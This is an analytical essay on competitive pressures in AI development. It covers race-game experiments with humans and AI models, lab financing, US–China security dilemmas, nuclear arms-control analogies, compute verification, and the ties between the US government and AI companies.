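People may not behave like the firms in these models, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had more than 300 online volunteers play a race in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but a winner who had often chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

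Neither of the two effects the experiment was planned to test for appeared. Players took no less risk when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and players who liked risk more in a separate test did not choose Unsafe more often. In a later analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because being behind had a clear effect in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

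Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People differed a lot from one another, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, reacted mostly to its rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano reacted mostly to the gap between the players.

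These rates are not a forecast of how an AI would run a lab. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters, the model's play depended on which letter stood for which word.

Neither study tests the whole mechanism. The risk in this game falls only on the winner, so players can't ruin each other and don't have to weigh a danger to everyone. Unsafe also pays more in each round, so some players may have chosen it for the money rather than to beat their rival. A version with no rival would show how many, but neither study includes one. The human data do support the claim that people often rush when a rival does, and this behaviour makes Fudenberg and Koh's middle case hard to escape.

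### Pressure from investors

Labs pay for their computing power largely with outside money, which adds to the pressure to race. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, more than any earlier offering, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But the company is unprofitable under standard accounting rules. It has also signed deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. The $81 billion it raised therefore covers little more than a year of that spending.

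The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and a lab that falls behind will find all of them harder to convince. Anthropic faced some of this pressure before the offering, when its revenue growth slowed and its finance chief had to reassure major investors, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. Its directors may legally put safety ahead of profit, but the company must still pay for computing.

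OpenAI has put off its own share offering, for reasons that seem to include money as well as safety. Sam Altman said in September that, given the concerns about safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders (Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after its offering, and Altman was reportedly holding out for a higher valuation (Dina (2026), *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

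OpenAI is still asking investors for money. It had hoped to raise $30 billion privately, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Staying private spares the company quarterly scrutiny by the stock market, but it must still convince investors that it can win.

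Executives say they can slow down alone, but only so far. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had discussed pausing as it reached new levels of capability, and that the rest of the industry and ideally foreign governments should join in. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but also that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because an executive who would rather not slow down has an incentive to say that others must go first. But they fit Gan's result that restraint achieves much less when a lab acts alone.

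### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his account, a lab can show that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals will copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or their good name. This is different from building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. His main evidence is from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

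This is one executive's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices. A better example may be Anthropic's promise on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The White House accord, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry, followed 17 days later. The timing is consistent with his account, but the White House was involved, so it is hard to tell a race to the top from ordinary political pressure.

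Economics gives good reason to expect some of what he describes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will look for a different agent. In the two-firm example, if customers' preference for careful firms cuts the fast firm's chance of winning from 80% to below 60%, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

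Competition gives labs less reason to prevent catastrophes, because a customer who chooses the safer lab gets almost none of the benefit, which is spread over everyone. The same article finds signs that labs neglect these risks, such as rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce the mistakes AI makes at work than to slow its development to a safer pace.

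Amodei also admits that his strategy works best for the leading lab, and that leading speeds up the whole field. A lab that follows this strategy has to move fast enough to lead before it can influence the others to be more careful, and its rivals see only another fast competitor.

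## Why is a race between states harder to restrain?

A large enough fine can make two rival firms careful, but nobody can impose one on the United States or China. A government that breaks a promise to slow down risks only retaliation from its rival, such as sanctions, sabotage or a faster AI programme. Fudenberg and Koh showed that firms can sometimes hold each other back by threatening to race, and governments can make the same threat. But a government that falls behind may lose security as well as income, and governments can hide their work better than companies can. Scholars of international relations have given several reasons why this makes restraint fragile.

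### When defence looks like attack

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to respond, even if no state wants a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then make itself safe without frightening others. It is also mild when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since a country that builds only fortifications is plainly not planning an invasion. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and states can't tell the two kinds of weapons apart.

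States have difficulty telling defensive AI from offensive AI because the same model can serve both purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps a power company repair them and helps an intelligence agency break in. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see the voluntary 30-day American review of new models as giving the United States a month's private use of a hacking tool.

In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). A Chinese official could give the same answer about the United States.

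### Who gains more

The concern for relative gains that Waltz described makes even safety work awkward to share, because a government has to consider whether its rival will use what it gains to build weapons. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful to an army.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually. But a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, so RAND considers comparing risk-management frameworks less risky than sharing technical work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the same worry about relative advantage applies to the US–China safety talks that followed the May 2026 summit.

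The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states care about who gains more only when the winner could profitably use its gain in a war. Nuclear weapons make a war between the United States and China ruinous for both, so the two should be able to make unequal deals about AI. Such deals become harder if either government believes that AI could cancel the other's deterrent.

### Promises that expire when power shifts

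War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked in 1995 why they sometimes fail, and one of his answers was the commitment problem, which becomes severe when one state is about to grow much stronger.

Suppose two states divide 100 a year. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking everything for good, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 a year from the war. War is therefore worth 40 a year to each, so both prefer an even split. Now suppose that from next year one state would win 90% of the time. War would then be worth nothing to the weaker state, and the stronger one would never accept less than 80. Even if the weaker state gets the whole 100 this year, it can expect at most 20 a year afterwards. Over ten years, it would get at most 280 from peace but can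 expect 400 from fighting now. An enforceable contract for an even split would give each state 500, but no court can hold the stronger state to such a contract.

Similarly, a president whose country was close to a decisive lead in AI might sincerely promise never to use it to coerce China. Beijing could not hold the next president to that promise, so it would have a reason to race harder, steal the model or sabotage the data centres first. As with Bull's objection to Hobbes, the danger is much greater if a lead in AI shifts power suddenly rather than gradually.

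### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

AI development is harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count. A training run takes place on chips inside a building that may also be answering customers' questions, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it. Governments therefore often have to guess how far a rival has got. Yet in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, better information could make the race more dangerous.

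Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, work out when each effect is stronger. In their model, two states each start with some capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, and the state that performs better is more likely to win. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its technology works 70% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A state that loses to a successful rival gets a share 1 − η of the prize, where η is enmity, meaning how much a state minds losing.

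The outcome then depends on decisiveness, written m, which measures how strongly a small lead affects who wins. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. At m = 6, a state with a 0.1 lead in performance wins about 65% of the time. When m is infinite, the better performer always wins.

Knowing the rival's position makes states more careful when they are far apart, because neither gains much by cutting safety, and less careful when they are close, because a small cut could win the race. In a perfectly decisive race where both know the gap, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity between the states (η), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50% at a gap of 0.45 and 90% at a gap of 0.09.

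In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is again 0.9. The race is safer if each state knows only its own capability when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if each state knows both capabilities when decisiveness is lower. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed an infinitely decisive race, the case in which knowledge adds the most risk. Greater enmity makes the race riskier at any level of information. The race is also riskier if the loser's own tests can cause a disaster too.

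Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the theory with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, could not check, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race, but it sped up the space race. The United States could see from the Sputnik launch that it was narrowly behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism believable, but Emery-Xu and his co-authors picked them to fit the theory.

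Published test results show that American and Chinese labs are months apart. In the model, a small, publicly known gap is very dangerous if the race is decisive and much less so otherwise. Emery, Park and Trager argue in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that AI is less decisive than Armstrong's model assumes, because progress can come from more computing power or better algorithms and nobody can be sure which will win. That argument weakens if AI systems start to do most AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

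### A bargain that needs no enforcer

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing some of its discoveries. In each period of their model, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady benefit. Any new discovery by the leading state could be "transformative AI", though nobody knows in advance which one will be. That discovery ends the race, permanently benefiting the winner and harming the loser.

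Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing and never try to cooperate again.

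The bargain holds without an outside enforcer when each side would lose more from a new race than it could gain by cheating. A laggard close behind has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it prefers to race. A leader far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it stops sharing. In one worked example, the bargain holds only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard breaks it at a gap of one, and the leader breaks it at three or more.

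This "Goldilocks" result holds only if the benefits of ordinary AI fall in a middle range. If they are small, a distant laggard gives up without a deal. If they are very large, no gap is safe. More surprisingly, the stakes also have to be high. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the deal failed at every gap, because the leader no longer feared losing enough to make a deal that ruled it out.

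The leader can pay the laggard not to race instead of sharing technology, but payments often fail where sharing would succeed. While the leader pays, its lead grows until it can stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresees this would start racing just before then, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that the leader still has reason to fear a race. A sharing deal can hold even when one side can't see whether the other is cheating, for example if transformative AI is many steps away or accidents would do great harm.

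Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb, and nine have one. The historian Dane Swango objects that the United States had not committed itself to such help when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped some countries that had not joined. Studies also suggest that countries are more likely to seek weapons after receiving civilian help, though joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

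The larger doubt is whether China would accept the role of laggard. It would have to give up any chance of the main prize, and Stafford and Trager note that minor powers under an ally's nuclear protection take risks that a major power would not. American policy is also an obstacle, since export controls are meant to withhold technology from China rather than share it.

### Cooperation without a sovereign

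The deal in *The IAEA Solution* rests on an older idea, that cooperation pays if the players expect to meet again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. If the game in the two-firm example were repeated, a firm that cheated would gain 14 once and then lose 18 in every later round, so care would be the better choice whenever the chance of another round was at least 44%.

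Kenneth Oye, who edited *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), added that cooperation is easier among a few players, because each can spot a cheat and punish it without hurting everyone else. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help states cooperate even though they cannot compel them to. Institutions supply information, make bargaining easier and give states a reason to protect their reputations.

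By these standards AI is a promising case, because two countries are home to nearly all the leading developers and they deal with each other constantly. Repetition is the weak point, because if one state can win the race for good, there is a last round, and nobody can punish a state for what it does then. As in Fearon's argument, much depends on whether a lead in AI would be permanent.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

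The United States and the Soviet Union met every condition that Oye listed. In 1972 they limited their missile launchers and agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to count the other's launchers. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further by having inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and keep a permanent post at the gates of a missile factory in each country. After the START I treaty of 1991, each side cut its deployed long-range warheads to about the 6,000 the treaty allowed. The Cold War was ending at the same time, so the treaty was not the only cause of the cuts.

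Other arms control agreements have failed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran a large secret programme. Iraq admitted nuclear inspectors to its declared sites while working on a bomb at undeclared ones. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

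Monitoring let the United States detect Russian cheating in time to respond, though it didn't prevent it. Building a missile force takes years, whereas a lab can train a model in months, so an AI agreement would need much earlier warning. Nuclear rivals could also stop building without losing much, because more warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack. Stafford and Trager think that AI has no such obvious stopping point, so the nuclear record makes restraint in AI look easier than it is.

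### Checking an AI agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: watching chips in known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two are manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a known site as a last resort. Very few companies are involved in producing new chips, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

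Hidden chips are harder to find, especially at smaller sites. The table gives each site's size in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The last column shows how long each site would take to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, if every chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | How the site looks from outside | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
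|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to hide | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 79 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Sites small enough to be missed are thus too slow, on their own, to train a large model with today's methods. But better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, and a state that tries to hide its data centres can conceal larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Roughly a million of the world's 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner.

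Location tracking is the method that has advanced furthest politically. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require Nvidia and other chipmakers to build location verification into exported chips (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). In the strictest form of tracking, a chip would answer a signal when it came online. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres.

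The chip industry's trade body called the bill's chip-tracking requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November the bill had still not been included in the annual defence act. The requirement is meant to stop smuggling to China, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing.

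Inspecting a known data centre requires fewer new methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that two countries could be jointly monitoring its gates and fences within two years, as inspectors did under START. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes adding cameras. It also proposes checking building plans to rule out secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do.

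Checking what the chips are computing is the least mature part of verification. Power use can give a rough idea of whether chips are training a model or serving customers. For a finer check, Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a device that records a mathematical fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a separate secure facility check it, without reading the company's secrets. The engineering firm Amodo describes two tests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Its own pilot reruns recorded work on a single rack of chips, and a government-funded team tries to defeat a larger testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), secure hardware that lets an AI chip provide evidence of its own work still needs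 research before a treaty could depend on it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would require owners to switch off their chips wherever inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Few governments would accept that today. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how the pledge will work, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

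### Is arms control the right model?

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of papers titled *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, but they disagree about the danger arms control would have to address.

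Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Emery-Xu's model supports Kreps's view on openness only where the race is not too decisive, and it doesn't support her view on speed. Brundage's view also fits companies' behaviour better, since a government in a hurry has more reason to keep secrets.

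In Fearon's account of the commitment problem, sudden shifts in power are very dangerous, but he doubts that AGI would produce one between nuclear states. An attacker would have to destroy every enemy weapon at the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or keep them off computer networks. Karl Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects a rival to neutralise its missiles may still attack the rival's AI programme first.

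Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the old treaties are a poor guide for AI because military and civilian AI are often the same, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would also reveal a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep their access to government contracts and large markets.

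This objection is strongest against rules about how a country uses AI. A limit on the size of training runs would be more like a limit on missiles, because inspectors could count chips and measure power use without judging what a model is for. The cartel would make military systems easier to recognise, which would ease the problem Jervis described, but its members could keep building more capable models as fast as they liked.

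## How does national security turn American AI companies into national champions?

A government that can rely on nobody else for protection wants its own side to have the best AI. The US government does not build its own AI, and the leading American models belong to private companies. To stay ahead of China, the government has to buy from those companies, help them or pressure them, and since 2025 it has done all three.

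An AI company can be a government's supplier, national champion or proxy. A supplier sells to the government and loses only the sale if it withdraws. A national champion is a company that a state favours, funds or protects because it helps the state in its rivalry with other states. A proxy is a company whose conduct the state steers, by reward or compulsion, towards the state's aims in that rivalry. The table gives a rough test for telling the three apart.

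| | Supplier | National champion | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how the product may be used? | The company and the government bargain | Mostly the company | The government |
| What does the company get? | Payment | Help that its rivals do not get | A reward for going along, or relief from a threat |
| What does it lose by leaving? | The sale | The help | Much more than the sale, such as other customers |

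### Contracts and classified networks

In November 2024, most of the American military's work with generative AI was still small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024). On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build AI agents for fighting, intelligence and office work (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The Decoder reported that the two-year contracts took a flexible form that falls outside the normal procurement rules.

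The government released more than 400 pages of the contract papers after The Intercept sued for them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that all four agreements require the labs and the military to share information with each other. The labs also agreed to forecast the dangers of their coming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", as quoted by the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that this lets companies judge the risks of their own products. The clause lets the Pentagon learn what AI will soon be able to do before ordinary customers, who find out at launch.

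The money is small. A lab that received the full amount would get $100 million a year, while Anthropic has committed to $70 billion of computing in twelve months. Labs had other reasons to sign, including gaining a foothold with a very large customer and, in OpenAI's case, a stated belief that the American military needs strong AI because its adversaries are adopting it.

Access to classified networks was the larger prize, and its terms are better evidence of who is in charge. OpenAI's agreement, signed on 27 February 2026, lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". By OpenAI's account in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), however, the company is a supplier that kept some control. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety filters, its engineers stay involved, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Intelligence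 agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

Google accepted looser terms in April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. But if the government can have the filters changed, it decides how the product behaves on those networks, which makes Google closer to a proxy in that part of its business.

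The Pentagon seems to have wanted something similar from OpenAI. One contract document describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", which would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording, which would still mean the Pentagon asked for it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract and then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out the matching section of the later classified agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI finally accepted.

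On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on secret and more highly classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* ties the deals to the rivalry between states, calling American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the eight were still settling details that day and that the Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying.

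Congress knows little more. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not given lawmakers the terms, and asked how it had chosen the companies. She singled out Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia that had not yet publicly released a model. A buyer may have sound reasons for choosing an untested supplier, such as wanting an American source of open models. But without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon chose a company for such reasons or as a favour.

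Anthropic was not on the list because it had insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one model had been a mistake in any case, because that model might have fallen behind the most advanced ones.

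Michael's policy of keeping several suppliers protects the military, but it also gives each lab a reason to race. A lab that slows down for safety can lose its place to one that does not, with little disruption to the Pentagon. The effect is probably modest while military contracts are a small part of the labs' income.

### Power, land and customers abroad

Data centres need electricity and building permits, and a government can do much to supply both. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in 2025, Amodei said the industry might need another 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, about as much as the whole American grid added in 2024. He presented this as necessary for staying ahead of China. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres, open federal land to them and look for ways to help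 finance them.

The companies wait less for the one input that money cannot buy quickly. The government gets data centres under American law, where it can protect them and could inspect them or switch them off. We would expect a national champion to get this kind of help, though the order favours an industry rather than a single firm.

Washington has also helped to sell American AI abroad. When Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Days later OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and several partners announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre there. Private companies could not have arranged this alone, because exporting the chips required American approval. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres. The deal also tied the Emirates, a rich country that might have bought Chinese equipment, to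 American equipment. That July, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to assemble export packages of American chips, models and software, with federal help for financing.

Amodei thinks this approach misunderstands AI. In his June 2026 essay, he criticises the instinct to treat AI as a product whose global spread serves American trade policy, and compares AI to nuclear weapons. He would rather democracies shared chips with each other and withheld them from adversaries. He had already warned at the Council that a host country with divided loyalties could take over a data centre and side with China. He and the administration agree that the state should back American AI, but disagree about which foreigners should have access to it.

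### Chip controls as help and as a burden

Export controls on chips are supposed to protect national security, but they also support American AI companies. An American lab competing with DeepSeek gains if DeepSeek cannot buy the best chips, much as a carmaker gains from a tariff on foreign cars. This support costs the Treasury almost nothing, because the chip companies pay for it in lost sales.

The first sweeping export controls came in October 2022. Nvidia, whose chips train most leading models, then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that met the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports too, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Three months later the administration reversed itself, as Brooke Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these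 sales to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share.

Taking a share of the revenue from H20 and H200 sales would not reduce any danger the chips posed to national security, so the government was evidently also pursuing other aims, such as revenue, trade talks with Beijing and Nvidia's hold on the Chinese market. Officials were also divided. The head of export control, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet he told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the chip had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

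The policy tightened again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China. A new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve these companies, and takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

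A company can have several relationships with its government at once, as Nvidia does. It supplies the Pentagon, and the president helped it in the Gulf. But in its trade with China it is closer to a proxy, because the government decides which chips it may sell and to whom, and for a time took a share of the proceeds. Nvidia could not end that relationship by turning down a contract, since the controls are law.

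It is hard to say how much the controls have helped American labs. Amodei calls them a major contributor to the American lead. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, and China had about 15%. But American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones, so these shares alone do not show how much of the gap is due to the controls.

### People who move between the two

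In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives reserve officers, including Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil. The Army gets advice from people who know what the technology can do, and their companies learn how the Army makes decisions and buys. People also move from the military to AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

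Hiring insiders does not always secure agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, co-founded Public First, a political group that lobbies for AI safety rules and is partly funded by Anthropic. When OpenAI described its classified deal, he told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract kept out the spy agencies. Of the channels, hiring insiders has the weakest evidence, because nobody has shown that any of these appointments changed a decision about buying or regulating AI.

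### Companies that argue from China

The companies also influence the state. A lab that wants something from Washington can easily argue that China will win the AI race if the government refuses. Companies have used this argument to make incompatible requests.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gave the fullest version in January 2025, a few days after the Chinese lab had startled investors with a strong, cheap model. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. He argued that they now mattered more:

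1. At any level of technique, more computing power gives a better model.
2. Better techniques cut the cost of a given model by perhaps four times a year, but companies spend the savings on a smarter model instead of keeping the money.
3. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would therefore still need millions of chips. He expected it in 2026 or 2027.
4. American companies would have those chips, and China would have them only if the controls failed.
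5. AI can help to build better AI, so whoever got there first might turn a short lead into a lasting one.

If China got the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with two AI powers, and he feared that China would put more of its effort into military uses. If it did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, led by the United States and its allies. He thought DeepSeek did not refute this, because it had about 50,000 chips worth around a billion dollars, and smugglers can hide that much but not tens of billions of dollars' worth.

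The argument about smuggling is good, and DeepSeek's success with tens of thousands of chips does not show what it could do without millions. The last step is much weaker, and it matters most for the race. An official in Beijing who believed it would conclude that China had to race harder, because of the commitment problem Fearon described. In his 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, but by the end of 2026 the leading Chinese labs were behind by months.

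Amodei wants to regulate American AI companies even as they compete with China. In his 2026 essay, he asks Congress to tighten chip controls and backs the pending MATCH and OVERWATCH bills as a start, but he also asks for binding tests of American models. He proposes checks on companies as well as on the state, citing the East India Company, which took on some powers of a government. At the Council in 2025, he said that one could imagine laws restraining companies in the United States and its allies. He found it hard to imagine either of two rival countries slowing down much in a race for something with so much economic and military value, though he hoped for a narrow deal on AI that escapes human control.

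OpenAI instead cited the rivalry with China to ask for government help. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from the growing number of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. It also argued that the United States would lose the race if American companies could not train on copyrighted material while Chinese ones could. That October, it asked the government to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and grid equipment, warning of an "electron gap" because China was adding far more power capacity each year than the United States.

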